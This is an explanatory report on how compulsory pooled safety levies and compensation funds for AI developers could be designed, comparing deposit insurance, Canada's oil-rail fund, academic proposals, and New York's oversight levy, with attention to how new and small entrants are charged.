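# Pooled safety levies on AI developers: how to design them and how to treat new entrants

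## What a pooled safety levy is and why new entrants are a problem for it

A pooled safety levy is a compulsory charge that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) pay into a shared fund or to the public body that oversees them. The money compensates people harmed by AI systems, covers damages that the company responsible cannot pay, or pays for oversight and safety research. The idea draws on older schemes, especially deposit insurance, in which banks pay premiums into a fund that repays depositors when a bank fails.

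Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and one of its models causes $10 billion of damage. A court can award the full $10 billion, but the victims will collect $2 billion at best, and less if lenders rank ahead of them. The other $8 billion is the residual liability, the part of the award that the responsible firm cannot pay. Without a fund, that loss stays with the victims, their own insurers and any government that chooses to help. A $5 billion fund, built up in advance from developers' contributions, would cover most of it but leave $3 billion uncovered.

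Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. For example, if an uninsured driver with no savings wrecks an expensive car, the owner can win in court and still get nothing, and the driver, who knows this, has less reason to be careful. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies this to AI by comparing a possible catastrophe to Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost $16 trillion in the United States alone. The largest technology groups might survive a bill the size of Katrina's, but most developers would not, and no company could pay for the pandemic. Tougher liability law does not solve this problem by itself. Strict liability, under which a company answers for harm whether or not it was careless, was gaining support in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction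 as an idea for forcing AI companies*), but victims still could not collect more than the company has.

A railway disaster in Canada illustrates this. In July 2013 a runaway oil train exploded in the Quebec village of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people, according to Reuters' *Canada demands oil trains carry more insurance, levy imposed* (2015). Planetizen's *Canada to Hold Shippers, Railways Fully Accountable for Oil-Train Derailments* reports that the railway had C$25 million of insurance, while Quebec expected to spend up to C$409 million on cleanup and rebuilding. The railway went bankrupt, and there was no fund to cover the damage, so the money came from litigation. According to Railway Age's *Transport Canada's "classified" Lac-Mégantic payment*, 24 parties paid into a C$460 million settlement in return for immunity from civil suits, including the cargo's owner, which paid US$110 million.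 The federal government also contributed.

Canada then created a fund for crude-oil rail accidents. *An Act to amend the Canada Transportation Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2015) requires freight railways to hold a minimum amount of insurance and makes them liable for these accidents up to that amount, without proof of fault. The fund pays all remaining costs. Transport Canada, the federal department, collects the money through a per-tonne levy on everyone who ships crude oil by rail.

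### Three uses of the money

Free-riding means benefiting from a fund without paying a fair share of its cost. What that involves depends on where the money goes.

Where the fund compensates victims or backs unpaid liabilities, it may have to pay for harm caused by a developer that has contributed nothing. That developer could cause no claims for twenty years and then suddenly cause enough to empty the fund, so the size of its missing contribution is a poor guide to the eventual loss.

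Oversight is a more predictable expense. A regulator has staff and a budget, and a developer that pays no fee uses inspectors' time that other developers pay for. Keeping evaluators independent is harder. Under draft legislation that Anthropic proposed in 2026, laboratories could end up paying the salaries of their own evaluators, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes as a conflict of interest. A pooled levy weakens the tie between an evaluator and the company it examines, but the industry still has influence if the payers also govern the pool. *The "Safe" in the Financial Safety Net* (2026), by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, warns that bankers on a deposit insurer's board have an incentive to keep contributions low.

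Safety research is different again, because one developer's use of a finding does not stop others from using it. Friedman points out that tools for aligning AI systems with human intentions are non-rival in this sense, and hard to keep from people who have not paid. Exempting a newcomer from a research levy therefore costs the pool only that newcomer's contribution. The danger is that every developer decides the pool can do without its contribution, and the research goes unfunded. The same exemption can be ruinous in a compensation fund, so a single levy that pays for both research and compensation needs separate rules for each.

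### The choices every fund must make

Deposit insurers have already worked through most of the design questions. The International Association of Deposit Insurers publishes the international standard for deposit insurance, the *Core Principles* (IADI, 2025). *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) applies a similar list of questions to AI.

The first question is whether membership should be compulsory, because the riskiest are the keenest to join a voluntary fund. This is called adverse selection. If breakdown cover has the same price for every car, for example, the owner of a fifteen-year-old car is keener to buy it than the owner of a new one, and the insurer ends up with the old cars. This is why Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue for compulsory membership. Under the IADI standard, only member banks may take insured deposits, and in their IMF paper Arda,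 Dobler and colleagues (2026) likewise want every bank to be a member.

Coverage means which kinds of harm the pool pays for and how much it pays. Friedman wants other developers to pay when a firm that a court has found liable cannot. Erdélyi and Erdélyi are concerned instead with harm so unforeseeable that a court may hold nobody liable. The IADI standard for deposit insurance protects most depositors in full but leaves a substantial share of the money in banks unprotected, so that large depositors monitor their bank. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a person whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack never chose the developer and had no way to monitor it.

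Limits on coverage exist because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver who has bought the full damage waiver on a hire car, for example, parks it in tighter spaces. Friedman's main remedy is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other firms pay nothing until the responsible firm has spent everything it has. The firm's solvency then works like the deductible on an insurance policy. He adds that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages a court awards, is itself moral hazard, and the public already bears the cost. A fund moves that cost to rival developers, who have a motive to watch each other and the expertise to do it. But the threshold has the least effect on a firm with little to lose, since a developer with $20 million in the bank has a deductible of only $20 million on a $10 billion disaster.

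The levy base is the quantity on which the fund calculates the charge. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, surveys AI revenue, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), chips, and data center electricity as possible bases for general taxation. The choice matters a good deal for new entrants. A laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing owes nothing on revenue, but it may owe a great deal on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. An electricity charge falls on whoever operates the data center, which may be another company.

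The fund must also decide whether to base the charge on risk. A flat levy does not depend on risk, although it may grow with volume. According to the law firm Cassels, the Canadian oil levy started at C$1.65 per tonne, and careful and careless shippers paid the same rate. A risk-based premium depends on how much the payer is expected to cost the fund. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer risk-based premiums because they consider them fairer and better at limiting moral hazard, but concede that they are complex to run. IADI's *Deposit Insurance in 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of deposit insurers charged different premiums to different banks in 2024, up from 43% in 2013. Even so, the IADI standard treats risk-based premiums as an aspiration for insurers able to set them, not a minimum requirement. An AI fund would start with almost no past failures to learn from, whereas bank supervisors have decades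 of them.

The next choice is when to collect the money. Pre-funding collects it before any loss, and post-event assessment collects it afterwards from the surviving members. Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour pre-funding because the money is there when victims need it, though members may turn out to have paid too much. Post-event assessment lets companies keep their cash until something goes wrong, but they then have to pay when they may be under strain themselves. It can also be unfair, because the firm that caused the disaster may have paid nothing, while one that opened the following year helps to pay for it.

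A pre-funded scheme needs a target, usually a reserve ratio, which is the fund's money divided by the exposure it guarantees. Deposit insurers held $404 billion in 2024, or 2.5% of insured deposits worldwide. They can calculate that percentage because banks record how much they hold in deposits. There is no comparable record of the harm an AI model might do, so an AI fund would have to base its target on an estimate that people could dispute.

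The last question is who pays when the money runs out. The fund can charge its members extra, the state can provide a loan or grant, or the fund can cap payouts and leave victims to bear the rest of their losses. In 2024, 72% of deposit insurers had a public backstop, and the IADI standard expects member banks to repay whatever the insurer draws from it. An AI fund with half a dozen large members would be in a weaker position, because one bankruptcy could cause its largest claim ever and remove one of its main contributors at the same time.

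### New developers, small developers and what to do with them

New entrants create problems of both fairness and solvency. Canada's oil levy is an example of the fairness problem. It was meant to build up C$250 million and then stop, and the minister may suspend and re-impose it. A company that starts shipping oil during a suspension benefits from protection that earlier shippers paid for.

A fund with $1 billion that guarantees $40 billion of exposure has a reserve ratio of 2.5%. If a new member adds $10 billion of exposure and pays nothing in, the ratio falls to 2%, and every potential victim is less protected even though nothing has gone wrong. This fall is called dilution, and an entry payment of $250 million would restore the ratio to 2.5%.

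Treating new and small developers as one group, as people often do, leads to bad rules. A new entrant has only recently come under the scheme, so it has no safety record from which to set a price and has made no past contributions, but it may be very well funded. A small developer is below a size threshold, where it may have been for fifteen years, and has few assets to seize and high fixed costs relative to its income. A revenue threshold would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product, while a spending threshold would cover it. A proposed New York law described in PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* uses spending, and would apply to any developer that put more than $1 billion into its models over three years. Canada's railway insurance rules base the requirement on the type and volume of dangerous goods carried rather than on company size,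 from C$25 million for short lines that carry few or none to C$1 billion for the two national railways, according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca.

Legislators have more options than charging in full or exempting.

| Treatment | What the newcomer pays | Who bears harm it cannot pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Covered exemption | Nothing | The fund, and so the other members |
| Uncovered exemption | Nothing | The victims, or taxpayers if the state steps in |
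| Reduced charge | A discounted levy | The fund; other members carry the discount |
| Deferred charge | The full levy, later | The fund, which loses the levy too if the newcomer fails first |
| Entry payment | A lump sum on joining, on top of the levy | The fund, with its reserve ratio partly or wholly restored |
| Security | A bond, deposit or guarantee posted in advance against its own liabilities | The security first, then the fund or the victims |
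| Limited cover | A full or reduced levy | The fund up to a cap, the victims above it |

A scheme can combine several of these. Canada deferred its two middle insurance requirements, C$100 million and C$250 million, until June 2017 so that short-line railways could adjust, according to the announcement *Mandatory minimum insurance requirements for railways*. The IADI standard lets a bank that misses some conditions join in exceptional cases, if there is a credible plan to fix the deficiencies by a set date. On the covered exemption, the IMF staff say the law should not let a fund pay for institutions that are not members and do not contribute. The uncovered exemption protects the fund's money but can leave people unsure whether they are covered. IADI's *The Impact of Financial Innovation and Digitalisation on Deposit Insurance Systems* warns that depositors may have less protection than they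 believe where insured and uninsured products are easy to mix up. Someone harmed by an AI system may not even know which developer's model was involved.

### The case for relief and the case against it

Supporters of relief can argue that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers. If reporting, audits and legal advice come to $5 million a year, they take 0.1% of a $5 billion budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Established developers can afford this and may even welcome it, because it keeps rivals out. A levy that entrenches three or four companies raises prices and slows research, and it may also reduce safety if the excluded firms had better ideas. Newcomers can also object that a fund with no data on them will overestimate their risk, or that they are refilling a fund that older firms emptied. Open-source developers are a particular concern. Kahn notes that strict liability could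 curtail open-source AI, and a levy on top of it would fall on projects with little revenue.

Opponents of an exemption reply that a small company can do as much harm as a large one. Friedman observes that a rule tied to a model's size goes out of date as new designs reach dangerous capabilities at smaller scales. Liability also deters thinly financed newcomers least, so exempting them removes financial pressure where it was already weakest. Developers could also game a threshold. A large developer could put its riskiest project into a new subsidiary, or a growing one could keep its reported revenue just below the cutoff.

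Much of the case for giving new entrants relief is sound, but it does not justify exempting them from the levy while the fund still covers them. High fixed costs are a reason for shorter forms and lower oversight fees. Competition and innovation are reasons for a subsidy, which a government can provide by paying new laboratories' premiums out of general taxation. The fund then loses no income, and voters can see the cost. It is still unclear how many developers a full charge would deter and how much extra risk an exemption would bring in.

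No single body of evidence can settle that. Existing proposals and laws show which of these choices legislators have addressed and which they have left open, but they show little about results. Economic models can show whether an exemption would increase or decrease care, entry and solvency under stated assumptions, but not by how much. Deposit insurance has a long record of real new entrants and losses, though in an industry whose exposure is far easier to measure. Funds for oil spills, failed insurers and similar risks are closer to the AI case in some respects, and statistical studies of such schemes can sometimes separate the effect of a price or a bond from other changes. Measurements of AI developers themselves help answer the more basic question of whether a fund could observe revenue, compute or risk well enough to charge for them.

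## Funds and fees proposed or enacted for AI developers

Since 2020, lawyers and insurance specialists have proposed several schemes to pay for harm caused by AI. The proposals show which questions their designers considered, and most of them don't address how to treat new entrants. They don't show how a fund would perform, because none of the schemes has collected a premium or paid a claim. From January 2027, New York will charge its largest AI developers for the cost of supervising them, but none of that money will go to victims.

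### Who would pay, and for what

One of the earliest plans covers harm for which courts may be unable to hold anyone liable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose AI guarantee schemes, which are compulsory funds modeled on those that protect bank depositors, insurance customers and investors. Someone hurt by an AI system could claim on the fund if the harm was legally unforeseeable, or if a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive to bring. Each sector would have its own fund inside the agency that already regulates it, so a misdiagnosed patient would claim on a health fund and a wrongly rejected borrower on a financial one.

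The claims process comes from Pearl, a legal scholar who proposed an American fund for people hurt in crashes of autonomous vehicles. The federal road safety agency would run the fund and finance it with a tax that buyers and sellers both pay when a vehicle is sold. Victims could choose between the fund and the courts, but anyone who accepted the fund's money would give up the right to sue. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, and those that did would pay their share of the tax, hand over data and take part in a programme to improve their designs. The fund would cover only injuries and deaths, and would pay for those in full.

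*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government indemnity for disasters too large for any company or insurer to cover. The government would pay claims that would otherwise fall on the developer. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, the other frontier firms, rather than the government, pay whatever a frontier firm cannot pay after a catastrophe. Friedman models this on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

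Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, prefers mandatory private insurance. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy it, and only against named catastrophes. Policies would have to cover about $2 billion or more and could not exclude biological attacks, critical infrastructure failures or system-wide failures of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision). He hopes the developers would respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sketch a larger structure that combines a mutual of frontier developers with residual liability and a government guarantee, though they call their discussion preliminary.

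Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in the AI insurance business, so he has a professional interest in the idea. He states that the company did not fund the 2025 research, and a note in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says he finished the work before joining. The *Agent Economy* paper has more than thirty authors, including employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and states that not all of them endorse every claim.

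| Proposal | Payers | What triggers a payment | Levy base | Timing | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies, sector by sector | Unforeseeable harm, or a claim too hard to litigate | Estimated risk | Before any loss | Nobody; industry money only |
| Pearl's vehicle fund | Sellers and buyers of autonomous vehicles | Injury or death in a crash | Vehicle sales | At each sale | None described |
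| Trout, government indemnity | Developers above a compute threshold | A disaster beyond private insurance | Effective compute, priced by survey | Per training run | The government, from the start |
| Friedman | The other frontier firms | A catastrophe the responsible firm cannot pay for | Compute, parameters, revenue | After the loss | None described |
| Trout, insurance mandate | A few frontier developers | Liability for named catastrophes | The insurer's estimate of risk | Premiums in advance | The insurer's capital |
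| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers, through a mutual | Catastrophic liability | Left open | Mostly in advance | The government, above the private layers |

### How each plan would set the charge

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would base contributions on criteria suited to each sector, such as the compensation that victims could expect to win in court. Expected court awards are an awkward basis for a fund that covers harm courts may not compensate at all. Estimating them also requires a record of past awards, which a new technology does not have.

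Trout's proposed 2024 survey is the most detailed attempt to set a price without such a record. A government agency would ask independent experts and developers how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute would be to cause a given disaster within a given time. The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even if the number of calculations stays the same.

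Because experts have little reason to work hard on a survey and developers have an incentive to play down the danger, Trout would pay respondents under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score well. For example, if 30% of respondents put the risk of some disaster above 1% and respondents had predicted 15%, that answer scores log(30/15), or about 0.69. An answer that 40% gave when respondents had predicted 60% scores log(40/60), or about −0.41. The rule rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so each of them should expect others to underestimate how common their view is.

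A developer would still gain from lying if a low estimate cut its own fee. Trout suggests excluding each developer's answers from the calculation of its own fee, so that underreporting helps only its rivals. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. He accepts that the method needs more testing. Even an honest survey would only collect what experts believe, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their beliefs against.

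Friedman instead proposes a formula for scoring each firm's risk, modeled on the one that sets American deposit insurance premiums. Its inputs could include compute, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Suppose a firm causes $10 billion of damage and can pay only $2 billion, and the three other frontier firms have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20. They would split the remaining $8 billion in proportion to their scores, owing $4 billion, $2.4 billion and $1.6 billion. Friedman wants firms to become safer to lower their scores, but none of those three inputs measures safety. A developer that spent heavily on testing would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. Counting parameters would also undercharge small but dangerous models, a weakness Friedman sees in size thresholds.

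Insurers would set their own prices under the insurance mandate. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost between $18 million and $30 million. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million, so his plan needs a mutual or some other special insurer to reach $2 billion.

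He also concedes that insurers may have to base prices on crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sector that uses its products. Such pricing can discourage a developer from deploying too much too quickly, but it does less to reward a developer that deploys the same amount more carefully. Insurers can, however, refuse to cover customers that lack particular safeguards.

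### Where the money would come from in a disaster

In May 2020, Erdélyi and Erdélyi considered a shock large enough to empty an AI fund a remote possibility. They therefore saw no need for post-event assessment or public money, though they allowed that this might change. Six years later, Trout and colleagues discuss AI catastrophes with direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. After such an event, a fund designed on the 2020 assumption might run out of money after paying only the first claimants.

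Under Trout's government indemnity, developers would pay fees in advance, but he recommends spending the money on public programmes related to AI, including safety research, rather than saving it. The government would therefore have to find the money to compensate victims after a disaster. The fee is in effect a tax on risk. If a newcomer paid too little, taxpayers would bear the loss rather than other developers. Trout adds that governments are themselves judgment-proof against the worst outcomes, such as human extinction.

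Trout's plan for the research money is meant to address free-riding. Developers would choose which safety projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions through quadratic financing, a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no top-up, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million. If a small developer then adds $250,000, the total rises to $20.25 million, and $4 million of the increase is public money. Small developers therefore have a good reason to take part, but large ones also have a reason to split a donation among several fake donors, and Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against that.

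Friedman's plan charges firms after a disaster, so they might face a bill for billions when investors were already abandoning the industry. Friedman expects firms to prepare by setting up mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms have done for claims against their lawyers. A mutual could offer basic cover to any firm that met minimum safety standards and more to firms that exceeded them. If the firms failed to prepare, one disaster could bankrupt several of them, and his outline includes no public layer of cover for the unpaid claims.

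Trout and colleagues propose that insurers and developers bear the first losses and the government the excess, an arrangement they take from American nuclear power. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or a contribution to the cost. Trout and colleagues also consider catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest in exchange for the risk of losing their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that these bonds could cover extreme AI risk and push laboratories towards tougher safety standards. Trout and colleagues are less optimistic, because such bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market and investors would know far less about a laboratory's models than the laboratory does.

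### Keeping the responsible firm careful

Friedman's main remedy for moral hazard is to make the responsible firm use up its own resources first, but he doubts that this is always wise for AI. The firm might be close to a major safety discovery, or better placed than anyone else to limit further harm. If it collapsed, its staff and technology could also end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor.

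He therefore considers other triggers. The rest of the industry could start paying once a judgment passed a fixed sum, or once the firm had spent a set percentage of what it could afford. An authority could decide case by case, or the industry could still pay only after the firm had exhausted its funds, with exceptions for unusual firms. To keep the firm careful, its rivals could lend it the money, and the government could restrict the firm's access to grants and regulatory safe harbours.

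A fixed-sum trigger would work badly for small developers. If the trigger were $1 billion, a developer worth $50 million that caused $800 million of damage would never reach it, and its victims would go without $750 million. A developer worth $100 billion would reach it easily and could pass on costs it was able to pay. Exceptions for firms considered too valuable to lose would also favor established laboratories, which could make that argument more easily than a company in its second year. Requiring a firm to exhaust its own resources first is harsher on the firm but leaves no such gap for victims, so it looks like the better default.

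Trout is more sceptical of pooled funds in general. He argues that national compensation funds financed by a fixed industry tax create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and make sense only alongside strict regulation. He bases this on theory and common sense, without data on such funds. The criticism applies fairly well to Pearl's vehicle tax, which does not reward safer manufacturers, although her conditions on data and design partly make up for this.

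Trout believes that a mutual would do better, because its members pay for one another's accidents and understand the technology well enough to check each other's work. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, describes a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents among peers and pool safety research. According to Trout's survey of the literature, most of the well-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, but those mutuals covered industries with a longer record of accidents than frontier AI has.

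### What a newcomer would face

Erdélyi and Erdélyi's design for the funds makes no special provision for new or small developers. Start-ups and large companies alike would have to join and pay a price that reflects their risk. Having separate funds for each sector would create a problem that was easier to overlook in 2020. A company with one general-purpose model may have customers in hospitals, banks and car factories, and could owe contributions to several funds at once. A company with a large legal department can manage this more easily than a ten-person start-up.

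Trout's indemnity would create a waiting period for new developers, perhaps by accident. A developer could train a frontier model only if it had taken part in the last survey, and he suggests holding the survey at regular intervals, such as yearly. If a yearly survey closed in January, a laboratory founded in February would have to wait almost a year before its first large training run. It would also miss the small discount Trout suggests for developers that have taken part in several surveys. An agency could avoid this wait by surveying new entrants when they apply, but they could then have a chance to see the earlier results.

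Under Friedman's plan, a newcomer could owe money for a disaster it had nothing to do with. In the earlier example, the three surviving firms had a combined risk score of 100. If a newcomer with a score of 5 had joined the week before the disaster, its share of the $8 billion would be about $381 million. That could bankrupt a young company and leave someone else to pay its share. A newcomer's liability therefore depends on who counts as a member and from what date. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman leaves the definition of membership to his longer academic paper.

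Trout's insurance mandate would apply only to frontier developers. One reason is that an insurer with a handful of large customers can study each of them closely, whereas one with hundreds of small customers spends more on paperwork and less on prevention. In a footnote, he suggests that if the mandate did cover small developers, the amount of insurance could rise with their level of activity. That would make the premium affordable but leave a small developer underinsured if one of its few products caused a very large loss.

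Trout's insurance mandate would help smaller firms by barring developers from meeting it through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. He argues that the largest technology groups would otherwise insure themselves and leave the rest of the industry without cover.

The mutual creates a more serious problem for newcomers. Trout expects his insurance mandate to produce an insurer with a near-monopoly. If the established laboratories own that insurer, they could keep a rival out of the market by refusing to insure it or by setting a price it could not afford. Trout and colleagues' sketch of the mutual has no admission rule. At a minimum, a law that made insurance compulsory would need to give applicants published entry conditions and an independent appeal.

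As a fallback, Trout suggests that if developers failed to form a mutual, the government could compel insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators permit where the ordinary market has failed. He expects premiums to be substantially higher than in a mutual and safety work to be somewhat weaker. But this arrangement could be fairer to new entrants, because they would apply to insurers rather than to their competitors.

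Several of these plans use thresholds to exempt some developers from payment, but leave open whether those developers are covered. A developer below Trout's compute limit pays no fee, and a firm outside Friedman's frontier group pays no share. A statute would have to say whether such developers are covered, because a court could otherwise face the question for the first time after a disaster.

### The charges already in law

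New York has enacted a levy on frontier developers that covers only the cost of oversight. Section 1428 of its General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's expenses before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must name its main owners in the statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

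A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but do not pay the levy. In a compensation fund this would be a covered exemption, but in an oversight levy it does little harm. If the office's budget stays the same, each new entrant that pays reduces the other payers' shares, whereas a new member of a compensation fund adds exposure.

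The law divides the cost in "pro rata shares" but does not define the basis for them. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers had to pay, equal shares would be $2 million each. If shares were proportional to revenue, a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay much less than that, and one with $50 billion would pay much more. The regulator would have to choose the basis in its rules or in practice.

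The penalties in the section are light. A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of $500 million. The office can levy an amount equal to the assessment owed for late payment. The state can also impose other penalties, and operating without paying is unlawful. Even so, a compensation fund with billions at stake would need stronger means of collection.

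California's SB 53 uses the same two tests as New York. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. The law imposes no levy, but since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). Illinois's equivalent, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028, which cost the developer money but put nothing into a shared fund.

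Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a broader test in Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework. The rules would apply to a developer of very large models if its AI revenue exceeded $500 million a year or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The budget condition would cover a well-funded new entrant before its first sale, when a revenue test could not. The test would still miss a laboratory that reached the frontier cheaply.

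The European Union has set more detailed rules for sharing the costs of supervision, though for online platforms and not for AI developers as such. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them. The Commission divides these costs by number of users, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing. Meta complained in 2024 that this left profitable companies to pay a disproportionate share. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong type of legal act.

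An AI levy could repeat the problems seen in both episodes. A cap based on profit would exempt a laboratory that was losing billions of dollars a year, however large or dangerous its models were. A vague formula invites lawsuits from the companies with the most money to spend on them, so New York's undefined shares could be challenged in court. Taxes meant to share the wealth AI creates have a different purpose, since they are not tied to the cost of harm or supervision.

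### What developers have paid voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund in October of that year. The four companies and philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn initially committed just over $10 million. The announcement did not list each company's contribution. Meta, Amazon and xAI were not among the original corporate donors, although Meta and Amazon joined the Forum in 2024.

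The fund pays for independent safety research and does not compensate anyone, so its size doesn't indicate how much a liability fund could raise. It does illustrate free-riding on research, since developers that gave nothing can also use the published results. The donors may have thought the work worthwhile anyway, or valued the good publicity, but $10 million is small compared with the $2 billion of cover in Trout's mandate. Donations on this scale are weak support for relying on voluntary giving.

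### Bills in late 2026

Congress had passed no federal law on frontier AI safety by late November 2026. Tam's list of provisions in the pending bills includes independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and powers to shut systems down, but no levy, compensation fund or compulsory insurance. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, published in October, described the competing bills as unlikely to advance soon and liability for frontier AI as unresolved.

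Some legislators are working on liability law. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that on 7 October a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks the same day. Easier lawsuits would help people harmed by solvent companies. They would also make Friedman's plan more effective, since rivals have little reason to fear residual liability if courts rarely find anyone liable.

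*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. In the summary, the committee calls for new legislation and a duty on developers to prevent harm, but does not mention a compensation fund.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, would let AI laboratories pay their independent evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each laboratory and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

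That rule prevents the crudest form of bribery, a bonus for a clean report, but a strict evaluator may still lose the next contract if the laboratory chooses who evaluates it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance on these grounds, because an insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate assessment.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. New York's levy pays for administering such obligations. If Congress removed many of them, the state might keep its power to charge developers but have much less supervision to fund.

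## Economic models of how the charge should be set

Economic models of a levy start from a developer's expected yearly cost to the fund, which is the yearly probability of a disaster multiplied by what the fund would have to pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. If the fund pays only what the developer cannot, it would pay $80 billion after a disaster, so the expected cost is 1% of that, or $800 million a year. The premium is therefore p × (H − A), where p is the yearly probability, H is the harm and A is the developer's assets.

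Disasters vary in size, so the fund has to add up the expected payouts for each size. Suppose the same developer has a 2% chance of causing $30 billion of harm and a 0.2% chance of causing $200 billion. The fund would pay $10 billion in the smaller disaster and $180 billion in the larger one, so the premium is $200 million plus $360 million. The larger disaster accounts for almost two-thirds of the premium, even though it is a tenth as likely and nobody has any data on it.

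### Why the premium should exceed the expected loss

A car insurer can charge little more than the expected loss and roughly break even every year, because one driver's accident has little to do with another's. Pennacchi (2009) argues in *Deposit Insurance* that this does not work for banks, which tend to fail together in recessions. His earlier study of 68 American banks found an average monthly correlation of 37.5% between the market values of their capital. A deposit insurer that charged only the expected loss would make small profits in most years and lose them all in a few bad ones.

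AI developers could fail together because they use similar training methods, so an attack that works on one model may work on several. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an $80 billion claim. The expected total is $8 billion a year whether or not the risks are related. If they are independent, the chance of two or more claims in one year is about 0.4%. If the only danger is a flaw that all ten share, there is a 1% chance each year of an $800 billion bill. Insuring against the shared flaw takes far more capital, and whoever provides it will want a return, so insurers add an amount to the expected loss, called a loading.

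Pennacchi adds that losses in a recession hurt more than the same losses in a boom, so investors charge extra for bearing them. He shows how to work out a fair insurance premium from bond yields. If a five-year Treasury note pays 4% and a risky bank's five-year note pays 6%, investors want 2% a year to bear the risk that the bank defaults, and an insurer that takes on the same risk should charge the same. These differences in yield are significantly larger than average default losses.

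An insurer that ignores this can even rank its members wrongly. In Pennacchi's model, a bank whose assets are more exposed to recessions earns a higher average return, so it costs the insurer less on average than an equally volatile bank with less exposure. A premium based on expected loss would therefore be lower for the bank that is more likely to fail during a crisis. An AI fund has a similar problem, because a large enough AI disaster could cause a recession.

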